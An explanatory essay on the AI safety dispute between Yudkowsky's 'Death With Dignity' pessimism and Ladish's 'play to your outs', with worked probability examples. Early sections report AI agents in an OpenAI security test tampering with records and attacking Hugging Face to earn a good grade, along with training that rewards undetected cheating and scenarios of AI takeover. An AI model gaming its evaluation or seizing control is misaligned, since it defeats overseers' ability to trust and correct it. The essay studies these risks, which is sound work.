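# Accurate Pessimism and Hopeful Assumptions in AI Safety Work

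## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

AI safety research tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale. Many people in the field think the odds of success are poor, and they disagree about how to work given those odds. One side warns that researchers keep assuming the problem is easier than it is because their plans could succeed only if it were. The other side answers that nobody can work on a problem without some hope of solving it, and that people should put their effort where it could change the outcome. The disagreement took its present form in late 2021 and early 2022, around remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

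### The alignment problem and p(doom)

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers actually want. The researcher Paul Christiano told reporters in October 2026, "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, 2026). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made modern chatbots possible.

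The difficulty begins in training, because a developer cannot write down everything it wants from a model. Instead, it sets the model tasks, grades the results, and adjusts the model to do more of whatever earned high grades. The grade only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can earn it by doing the task well or by fooling the grader, and training strengthens either habit. Penalising the cheating that the developer catches discourages cheating in general, but it also rewards cheating that nobody notices. Christiano described this pattern in three lectures in November 2026, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). His main example was a security test at OpenAI in which AI agents took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. The agents tampered with records and attacked the platform Hugging Face to get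 a good mark, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

An agent that cheats on a test does limited damage, and the larger worry is systems that people could no longer stop. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Joe Carlsmith explains that an existential risk is a risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire future and potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent loss of control to machines could also count, even if people survived.

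A person's p(doom) is their probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who quote a p(doom) may have different events or deadlines in mind. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports two forecasts that differ in both. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, while an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3% for the whole century. These results are compatible because the panel counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and many such losses could occur without causing extinction.

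### Conditional probability and calibration

Suppose a traveller has to take a train to the airport. If the train is on time, which happens on 60% of days, she has a 95% chance of catching her flight. If it is late, she has a 10% chance. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%.

The 95% is a conditional probability, which assumes that the train is on time, and the 61% is the unconditional estimate. Both are correct. The traveller can reasonably ask which security queue to join if the train is on time, and "conditioning on an assumption" means only asking this kind of question. She makes a mistake if she tells the friend meeting her that she is 95% sure to arrive, or if she never looks up the next flight. In the AI debate, the punctual train corresponds to a favourable assumption, a claim about the world that, if true, makes a plan for AI safety more likely to work.

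Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, which makes it hard to judge for p(doom), because whether humanity survives advanced AI will be settled only once. Christiano said in his first lecture that there is no reference class of similar cases that would give a figure such as 10% or 50%, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

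People can still check their judgment on related questions that do get answered. Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's organisation at the time, described one such exercise in a passage printed ahead of a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. Soares adjusted his beliefs until progress in AI surprised him by its speed about as often as by its slowness, and he ended up expecting rapid progress. Someone whom events keep surprising in the same direction has biased expectations. But the exercise only tests beliefs about how fast AI will arrive, not about whether it will kill anyone when it does.

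### From an unknown "miracle" to "Death With Dignity"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. For most of its history it focused on technical alignment research. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from anonymous invitees in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript in November. One participant asked what researchers should work on if he could direct them all. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know and saw no way out "through hard work alone". That left hoping for a "miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and preparing for it without knowing what it would be. He thought this preparation probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on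 the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he considered most likely.

Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a positive model violation, a surprise that shows a pessimistic picture of the problem to be wrong in a helpful way. The word is misleading because such a surprise need not be vanishingly rare. To prepare for one, he wanted a machine-learning project staffed by people he could trust, with results that stayed private. He had only "a few stupid ideas" to try there himself, but he argued that any world that got a lucky break would plausibly need a project of this kind to exploit it. If the methods for building powerful AI were already public by then, competitors might need only three more months to build their own, and the lucky project would have no time to use what it had learned.

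Yudkowsky also added a concession before publication. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, had reminded him that pessimism about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky passed this warning on to readers and said he thought some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world.

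Yudkowsky was by then in the habit of talking about dignity. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects excerpts from conversations that MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022. In one scenario, an early AI learns to avoid actions that its operators would flag as bad. In the outcome Yudkowsky considered most likely, the operators congratulate themselves on having such a well-behaved system. If they recognise the danger and back off, they still die, but with what he considered unrealistic amounts of dignity.

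On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival. Most of the post consists of imagined questions and answers, including a reply to people who act as if their own scheme will work, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. The last question is whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then partly retracts the answer.

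Many readers could not tell what to make of this. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. As far as he knew, only the title and the answer to that last question were jokes. The title was funny because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of framing one's own motivation is a strategy. The rest stated Yudkowsky's views honestly, although the "0%" chances of survival were not meant literally. Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share the outlook. The pessimism was not new. In 2014, a newspaper had paraphrased Soares as giving a 5% chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

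### What each side holds

Yudkowsky's side holds that people should start from the unconditional estimate, the chance of survival with every possibility counted, and keep reasoning from it even if it is bleak. They can still make small improvements to terrible odds, speak plainly about the danger, and build skills and teams that would be useful if part of the pessimistic picture turned out to be wrong. But they should not pick the particular piece of good luck their plan requires and act as if they had it. On this view, good luck, if it comes, will probably come from somewhere else, and people who have stopped looking at the real situation are less likely to notice it.

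Jeffrey Ladish wrote the reply with the best-known slogan, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In card games, an "out" is an unlikely event that would still let a losing player win. A player of the card game Magic who faces long odds knows she will probably lose, and Ladish stressed that such players "don't delude themselves about that". She still watches for the cards that could save her and tries to win until the game is over. On this view, people deciding how to spend their time should give little weight to the worlds in which nothing helps, because no choice makes a difference there. They should put their effort into the worlds where it can matter, and aim to win rather than to lose respectably.

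The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Neither side wants anyone to misjudge the odds, and both want to be ready for luck. Ladish himself raised Yudkowsky's objection, conceding that his frame could tempt people into "comfortable improbabilities", favourable assumptions that a person thinks unlikely but reasons from because the alternative is unpleasant. He asked people not to do this. The two disagree about whether to name the lucky event in advance. Yudkowsky wanted to prepare for a miracle he could not describe, which favours general-purpose capacity. In Ladish's frame, a player who counts her outs knows which cards she needs and plans her play around them. This is more efficient if she has the right cards in mind, but after enough turns she may start to expect them.

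### Who shares the grave estimates

The dispute is not confined to one unusually gloomy institute, and Christiano is the best evidence of that. For years he was at the opposite end of the field from Yudkowsky. One commenter under his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) recalled the two as the field's main thinkers, with Christiano arguing that alignment was relatively tractable. But on 9 November 2026, in Toronto, he opened his first lecture by saying that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

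He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as helpless as one individual against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He also saw material risk within six to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said six to 18 months the following night, which suggests the dates are rough.

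Christiano's two estimates need the same care as the traveller's, because only one is conditional. He said takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could, which he hopes they won't do. His unconditional estimate is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, from the September statement he wrote on joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The two estimates can be consistent. For example, if the chance of takeover within three years were 50% in an all-out race and 10% otherwise, a one-in-eight chance of such a race would give 15% overall. (The 10% and the one-in-eight are invented for illustration, and Christiano set no deadline on the coin flip.) He may also have become more worried between the two statements. Infobae reports that over those two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration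 in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds.

Conditions like these are easily lost. In his introduction to the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin puts the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", then later in the same sentence talks about driving it "down from 50%". A listener could think that 50% was Christiano's forecast. Another figure in circulation is one in three within a year. In Patel's version, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), this is the chance that, with no slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist, not the chance that AI will take over.

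Other prominent researchers put the risk very low. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Emily Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He blames the recent incidents with rogue agents, which alarm Christiano, on leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test them, according to Ana Maria Constantin in *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026). LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to Park Ji-eun's Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (2026). He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people already have. He also said that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge, because progress comes gradually in many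 fields. Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), also rejects the idea of extinction by 2030, but grants that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

LeCun's "zero", taken literally, is no more a calibrated estimate than Yudkowsky's 0% chance of survival. LeCun also said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft, provided that people set proper safety standards. Christiano could accept most of that claim and still doubt that people will set them.

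### Belief, work and feeling

People on both sides often confuse the questions of what to believe, what to work on and what to feel. Only evidence is relevant to what to believe. Bensinger made this point in the discussion under the April post, where he argued that high and low values of p(doom) are both factual claims and deserve equal scrutiny. Whether an estimate is depressing or sounds brave or serious has no bearing on whether it is correct.

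A person's choice of what to work on depends on what they could change as well as what they believe. Christiano's main job is running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. BetaKit reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He works on it anyway, and he doesn't need to overestimate its chances to do so.

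Feelings are a separate matter, since people who agree on the facts can feel very differently about them. One commenter under the April post advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. That advice is sensible for moods but would be terrible for probabilities, and Yudkowsky complains that people apply it to probabilities anyway. In his account, a researcher who could not bear to get up in the morning if the odds were very bad, or whose plan needs better odds, gradually becomes more optimistic in their estimate. His critics worry about the reverse effect, in which a bleak estimate makes a person feel hopeless and stop trying.

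## The argument for assuming a survivable world

A researcher can base a plan on a favourable assumption without claiming that the assumption is likely. The argument for doing so is that if the assumption is false, everyone dies whatever the researcher does, so acting as if it were true loses nothing. In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky gives this argument to an imagined questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world. When Yudkowsky objects, the questioner restates it in terms of expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The questioner now claims that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the worlds where the scheme is feasible.

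### Why a long shot can be worth taking

The questioner is right that a bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He thinks the gamble is the better choice, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. In one of his arguments, 1,000 people are drowning. The safe option saves one of them at random, so each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each of them a 1% chance, so all of them would want the rescuer to take it.

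Another of his arguments breaks the small probability into a series of coin flips. Suppose a person is indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and flipping a coin to save either twice as many or nobody. Seven such swaps lead from saving one person for certain to a 0.8% chance of saving 128. The original gamble offers a higher chance of saving more people, so this person should prefer it to the sure rescue. Carlsmith concludes that a career devoted to preventing a 1% existential risk can be worth it. He adds that people who take a gamble with a low chance of success should still try to make failure less likely.

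In each of these examples, the gambler accepts that the chance of success is only 1% and compares the gamble with a particular alternative. If the safe option saved 20 people instead of one, it would give everyone in the water a 2% chance of survival, and they would want the rescuer to choose it. Yudkowsky's questioner skips this comparison by assuming that the alternatives are worth nothing.

### The full calculation

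Let A be the favourable assumption and P(A) the probability that it is true. A plan's gain is the number of percentage points it adds to humanity's chance of survival. Then:

expected gain = P(A) × (gain if A is true) + P(not A) × (gain if A is false)

Let A be the claim that the training methods that make today's AI systems behave as intended will also work on far more capable ones, and suppose A has a 10% chance of being true. Someone who reasons from A alone looks only at a plan's gain if A is true and ignores its gain if A is false. Plan P refines the current methods. Plan Q trains a team that can quickly test new ones. All the numbers below are invented, and the last two rows each change one of them.

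| Plan | Gain if A is true (10%) | Gain if A is false (90%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| P, if it does harm when A is false | 20 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Q, if it is useless when A is false | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Someone who reasons from A alone will think P is 20 times as good as Q. But Q has the higher expected gain, and 2.7 of its 2.8 points come from the worlds where A is false, which the questioner ignored. Those worlds are nine times as probable as the worlds where A is true, so rounding a three-point gain in them down to zero changes the answer. Such rounding is tempting when survival is unlikely anyway, and Yudkowsky's habit of writing "0%" for humanity's chances encourages it.

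If P also loses one point when A is false, perhaps because it gives developers false confidence, its expected gain falls to 1.1. If that loss were about 2.2 points, P would be no better than doing nothing.

In the last row, Q is useless when A is false. A harmless P therefore beats Q by 2.0 to 0.1, and the questioner's shortcut gives the right answer. If no available plan makes any difference when A is false, the second half of the sum is zero for all of them. P(A) then scales every plan's remaining gain by the same factor, so it cannot affect which plan is best.

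A person may therefore choose a plan by considering only the worlds where A is true if three conditions hold: nothing would help in the other worlds, the plan does no harm there, and no other assumption offers a better bet. A thorough check of the first condition would also cover the last, but people tend to consider only the plans they already have in mind. A commenter under *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* described how this goes wrong with drastic schemes to delay AI, which can look rational to someone who thinks there is no other way to avoid losing the future. The commenter wrote that nobody consciously assumes that no one on Earth has a better idea, and that people "only need to fail to ask themselves the right questions".

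Whether the first condition holds depends largely on how broad the assumption is. If A is "some human action could still prevent catastrophe", then nothing helps when A is false, so anyone may reason from it. But this assumption is compatible with P, Q and almost any other plan, so it gives no reason to choose one of them. If A is "my scheme can work", it favours a particular plan, but other people's plans might well help when it is false. The questioner's argument is persuasive because it defends the narrow assumption with a justification that applies to the broad one.

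Ladish looked for a middle position. He distinguished comfortable but improbable assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably won't happen in time.

The formula supports him if the thing really is necessary, but it also shows which necessary thing to prefer. Suppose survival requires three independent successes, two with a 50% chance and one with a 10% chance, for 2.5% overall. Raising one of the 50% chances to 60% brings the total to 3%, while raising the 10% chance to 20% brings it to 5%. The same ten-point improvement adds five times as much to the overall chance when it goes to the least likely success, which is often the one people would rather assume will happen without their help.

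These gains are in percentage points, although Yudkowsky measures dignity in log-odds, and the two units can rank options differently. A commenter under the April post asked readers to compare a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin flip between 0.1% and 1%. The coin flip is better because it gives a 0.55% chance on average. But averaging the log-odds of the two outcomes gives the equivalent of a flat 0.3%, so a person who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. Someone replying in the thread defended log-odds as a guide for the short run, by analogy with a gambler who stakes only part of their money because they expect to make more bets later. Log-odds are a reasonable way to value many small projects whose effects build on one another, but percentage points give the right answer for a single choice between P and Q.

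### What the choice commits a person to

When the conditions hold, the argument justifies choosing plan P, but it gives the researcher no reason to change the 10% probability of A.

In an example from Carlsmith, a gardener wants to go for a walk but has heard that deer may come and eat the garden, which is worth ten walks to the gardener. Going makes sense only if the chance of deer is below 10%. A gardener who refuses to estimate that chance still has to go or stay, and going implies treating the chance as below 10%. But the gardener can go without believing that the deer will stay away.

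In the first two rows of the table, P and Q score the same when P(A) is about 13.6%. A researcher who accepts the other numbers and chooses P is treating A as at least about 14% likely, even if they never state a figure. Since nobody in this field can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 14% chance, the two plans are close, and reasonable people could choose either. But a researcher who believed A was 50% likely would calculate 10 points for P against 2 for Q and clearly prefer P.

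*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that when people respond to bad odds by persuading themselves that something they can do makes survival likely, the error spreads to other beliefs through inference. They then make poor predictions about AI and silly decisions. For example, someone who had talked themselves into A would probably also dismiss early signs of trouble and see less need for governments to slow AI development. A later section discusses whether people can act on a premise for years without starting to believe it.

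### What surviving worlds look like

Yudkowsky's main reply to the questioner was that in the worlds where humanity survives, people stayed in contact with an awful reality and kept trying to improve their chances, so they had the resources and the sanity to use a positive model violation (a favorable surprise) when one came. Nobody in those worlds thought up a harebrained scheme, dismissed the obvious objections because "we have to bet on it working", and turned out to be right. He accepts that favorable surprises happen, but thinks the particular one that somebody's plan requires is much less likely.

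That last claim has to be true, since one particular surprise cannot be more probable than the whole set it belongs to. But it does not follow that people should prepare for surprises in general, because general preparation may be less useful when the surprise comes. Suppose there are ten possible lucky breaks, each with a 3% chance, and at most one will happen. A plan designed around one of them adds 20 points if it happens, for an expected gain of 0.6 points. General preparation has a 30% chance of being useful, so it does better as long as it adds more than two points (a tenth of the specialised plan's 20) whichever break occurs.

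The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the value of specialised work a general capability can deliver. A team that is good at running machine-learning experiments could probably use many kinds of lucky break. But if the break were a mathematical insight, perhaps only a specialist who had spent ten years on the relevant theory could use it. Yudkowsky's picture of the surviving worlds is a forecast that general capability will usually matter more. That forecast is plausible, given how low the two-point bar is, but nobody has a record of surviving worlds to check it against.

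Someone can accept the reply without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism. A commenter who put the risk of doom at 20% and disagreed with most of the April post's empirical claims still agreed that saying "if there's a chance, it has to be X" very often dooms a person from the start. The commenter thought that preparing more loosely for good surprises was often better.

### Plans that look as if they might work

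Yudkowsky also argued that people overrate their schemes' chances of working. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. He wrote that if a scheme in a complicated and untested field seems to have a 40% chance, its real chance is 0%. He compared AI alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where surprises are usually bad. When an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rockets, the prototype explodes even earlier than expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

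He is very likely right about the direction of the error. A person who picks the best-looking of many schemes tends to pick one they have overestimated. Another commenter under the April post applied this to the whole field, arguing that the people most optimistic about an approach stay with it longest, so overconfident people end up doing most of the work on it.

The size of the correction is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky gave no tally of past schemes to support his figures, and he cannot have meant a drop from 40% to exactly zero literally. More importantly, the estimate for plan Q needs correcting too. If both plans are half as good as they look, P adds 1.0 point and Q adds 1.4, so the ranking stays the same. The correction counts against P in particular only if P depends on more untested claims than Q does. That will often be true of clever schemes, but someone has to show it case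 by case.

Yudkowsky also objected that desperate schemes usually do harm. He thought that they draw resources away from better efforts, and that their inventors tend to dismiss every criticism by saying that otherwise we are all doomed. The lost resources matter, but comparing P with Q already accounts for them, so subtracting them from P's gain would count them twice. Direct damage, such as a political backlash or a faster AI race, belongs in the column for worlds where A is false, but it can also occur in worlds where A is true.

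A commenter on the April post recalled that people worried about AI risk helped convince Elon Musk of the danger in 2014. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, but he also helped create OpenAI. The commenter said that many people in the field considered this one of the most damaging moves in its history, though not everyone agreed. Persuading a rich and influential person was a sensible plan, so the example suggests that even sensible plans can do great harm.

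The commenters under Ladish's post disagreed about how much this should worry people. One pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that would do huge damage than one that would solve the problem. So a slogan that inspired many good plans and a few reckless ones could do more harm than good. Ladish called the concern legitimate but thought that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The example offers limited comfort, because the attack still killed more than a dozen people.

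### How assumptions multiply

The objection with the clearest mathematics is that people never stop at one assumption. Yudkowsky says that they keep encountering unpleasant facts, and each time they tell themselves that they are doomed if this one is true, so they may as well assume it is false. They usually don't notice that they are doing this, let alone count their assumptions. The next section describes a puzzle-game exercise that tests how readily people make such assumptions.

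Suppose a plan depends on five favourable assumptions, and its author gives each a 70% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A plan with a 17% chance of saving the world would be well worth pursuing. But if wishful thinking has raised each estimate and the assumptions deserve only 30% each, the chance is about 0.2%. The author has then overestimated each assumption by a factor of 2.3 and the whole plan by a factor of nearly 70.

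Both results assume independence, meaning that learning that one assumption is true would not change the probability of the others. But favourable assumptions are often true for the same underlying reason. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is fundamentally easier than the pessimists think. If it is, each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of being true; if not, each has a 10% chance. Each assumption still has a 30% chance overall (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the chance that all five are true is about 15%, roughly 60 times the figure for independent assumptions, because most of the uncertainty is about whether alignment is easier.

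Dependence can also make a plan less likely to work. For example, a plan might assume both that AI progress will slow down enough to leave time for research and that AI systems will soon be able to do most of that research. Each assumption might be plausible, but each makes the other less likely. The chance that all five assumptions at 70% are true could be anywhere from zero, if they conflict badly enough, to 70%, if they always come true or fail together. An author can't work out where in that range the plan falls from the separate probabilities alone.

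To find out, the author has to estimate each assumption on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. For three assumptions, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This equation is always correct, whether or not the assumptions are independent.

Yudkowsky drew a stricter lesson, writing that if expected utility could ever justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". A commenter under Ladish's post remembered a softer version, "approximately once". Yudkowsky did not derive the rule, but there is a good argument for something close to it. In Carlsmith's series of coin flips, each flip halves the chance of success and doubles the number of lives at stake, so the bet never gets worse. But the chance of survival cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. A plan that works only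 if one 10% assumption is true can add at most 10 percentage points to that chance. A plan that needs two such assumptions, if they are independent, can add at most one point, and a plan that needs three can add at most a tenth of a point. Plan Q adds 2.8 points, so a plan that needs one such assumption could beat it, but a plan that needs two could not.

The rule also guards against adding a second assumption without reconsidering the plan. Plan P had an expected gain of 2.0 points because it would add 20 points if A were true. Suppose the researcher then discovers that P also needs a second assumption, which has a 30% chance of being true if A is. The expected gain if A is true drops from 20 points to 6, and the overall expected gain drops from 2.0 to 0.6. The researcher should now compare P with the alternatives again, and might well switch.

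The limit of "exactly one" is harder to defend if taken literally. Three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 73% chance of all being true, far better than a single assumption with a 10% chance. The count also depends on wording, since anyone can join two assumptions with "and" and call them one. The number that matters is the probability that everything the plan needs is true. Yudkowsky's rule is useful mainly because people who are about to make a second improbable assumption seldom calculate that probability.

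### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people, and Yudkowsky is the best-known critic of its misuse. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

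Trump won the nomination. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky called the forecast a clear case of an error he had long warned against, though he admitted that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance. The error, which he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them until the outcome looks almost impossible.

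The most technical part of the error was failing to condition later stages on earlier ones. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's 50% for each remaining stage implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably strong, and Silver needed to estimate the fifth stage for that candidate rather than for Trump as he appeared in August 2015. But this can't be the whole explanation, because replacing Silver's 25% with the markets' 75% for the last two stages raises the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%. Either some of the earlier stages should also have been above 50%, or Trump's nomination really was unlikely, and we can't tell which from a single election.

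People also make the error because they are reluctant to use extreme probabilities. They may assign 80% to a stage that is 98% certain, and doing this for five stages lowers the estimate for the outcome from 90% to 33%. Someone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can exploit this by splitting the outcome into more stages. Another common mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

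Such a calculation would have been badly wrong about image generators. To draw a good picture from a written description, a program has to get the anatomy, perspective and lighting right and choose colours that go well together. Anyone who had treated these as separate problems and multiplied a modest chance of solving each would have concluded that such programs were almost impossible. But the problems were related, and the same training made progress on all of them at once. A pessimist about AI can answer that developers had many attempts, and that the bad pictures from early image generators did little harm, whereas a first mistake with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to try again.

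The best-known multiplied estimate of AI risk comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones were true:

- Developers become able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
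- Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that are attractive to deploy but would seek power (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power in damaging ways (65%).
- They end up permanently disempowering humanity (40%).
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's report gives a risk of about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but he thought that estimate was much too low.

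Carlsmith conditioned each premise on the ones before it, which avoids Silver's mistake, but his result is still very sensitive to moderate changes in the probabilities. With probabilities of 80%, 95%, 70%, 85%, 70% and 95%, none of which would sound extreme to someone who takes the risk seriously, the product is 30%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Listing the premises makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but it does not make the final number reliable.

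Jeff Kaufman, Yudkowsky's other target, defended the method. He had used a chain of steps to estimate how likely cronyics was to work, meaning that future medicine could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work. Before doing the calculation, he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, and he would have done so if the result had been high enough. He also argued that people have few other ways to estimate something large and uncertain, and that working through the steps helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and how much can go wrong.

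Kaufman's defence is strongest for the kind of plan that Yudkowsky criticised in the April post. The plan's author already wants it to work and is more likely to leave out a necessary step than to invent an unnecessary one. A sceptic examining someone else's plan is tempted to invent unnecessary steps. Both need to check whether the plan would fail completely or only do less good without each assumption, and how likely each assumption is if the earlier ones are true.

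Even when the multiplication is correct, it gives only the chance that one plan's assumptions are all true. If a plan needs five independent strokes of luck with a 30% chance each, its chance of working is about 0.2%, but it doesn't follow that p(doom) is 99.8%, because humanity might survive in some other way.

Adding up the other ways to survive can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that when an event can happen in any of many ways, a small overestimate of the chance of each can add up to a large overestimate of the total. Ten independent ways to survive with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one of them works. If the chance of each is really 3%, the total is 26%. If all ten require AI developers to slow down first, the total can't exceed the chance that the developers do.

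## How convenient assumptions enter plans

Yudkowsky's complaint that people keep assuming away unpleasant facts is a psychological claim, and the most vivid evidence for it comes from a puzzle game.

### The Baba Is You exercise

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, words on movable blocks spell out each level's rules, and players change the rules by pushing the blocks. People normally learn a level by trying things. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Raymond Arnold, 2024) describes a workshop exercise in which participants instead had to write out a complete plan before making a move, give each step a probability, and aim to solve the level on the first try. If they didn't know how part of the level worked, they had to guess, and Arnold recommended making two or three guesses and planning for each.

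Arnold ran the exercise one-to-one with three junior alignment researchers. Two were new to the game and the third had played a little. Each studied a hard level for a while and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true, carried out the plan, and failed because the assumption was false. They then each chose a different assumption, admitting that they found it likely only because the level seemed unsolvable without it. They gave this one about 70% as well, and failed again. The third round went the same way, and all nine forecasts were wrong. One participant eventually went down to 60%, which was the only sign that anyone had learned from failure.

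If the forecasts had been calibrated and independent, nine made at 70% confidence would all fail about once in 50,000 tries (0.3⁹), or once in 38,000 allowing for the one made at 60%. But they were not independent. Each player made three forecasts about one level, so a single misunderstanding could ruin all three. The game is also designed to be counterintuitive, so whatever fooled one player could easily fool the others. If it was certain to fool them, the three sessions provide no more evidence than one, and a calibrated player would fail three times in a row about once in 37 tries.

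The 1-in-37 figure holds however closely one player's attempts are related, because a forecast made after a failure should take that failure into account. A player who did this properly and still said 70% each time would fail three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. The players' mistake was to start again from 70% without considering their earlier failures.

Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results, including one person who was 90% sure of a plan that failed. Arnold later tried a mixed group that included more experienced AI safety people, several of them pessimists, and thought they did better overall. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and failed each time. Three failures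 at 50% happen one time in eight, so Bob's estimates were reasonable. But Bob had expected different kinds of surprises from the ones that occurred, and was left shaken and unsure whether long-term planning was possible at all.

The second group's members were more experienced as well as more pessimistic, and a handful of people is too few to show whether their pessimism explains their results. The samples throughout were tiny and informal. Arnold did not know whether the first three had ever practised making forecasts.

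A deeper problem is that everyone knew the level had a solution, because someone had designed it that way. That makes "this must be true, or the level is impossible" a real argument. Suppose a player would normally give an assumption a 10% chance of being the key to the level. Learning that the level is solvable should raise that chance by an amount that depends on how likely the other possible keys are. If the others had a combined chance of 30%, the assumption rises to 25%. It reaches 70% only if they had a combined chance of about 4%. The players could think of no other keys, and they reasoned as if hardly any existed.

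The same argument is much weaker for alignment, because nobody has guaranteed that the problem has a solution people can find in time. Researchers may therefore be less prone to this mistake than people playing a game. Or they may be more prone to it, because the players learned within minutes that they were wrong, while researchers can work on a plan for years without finding out whether it is wrong.

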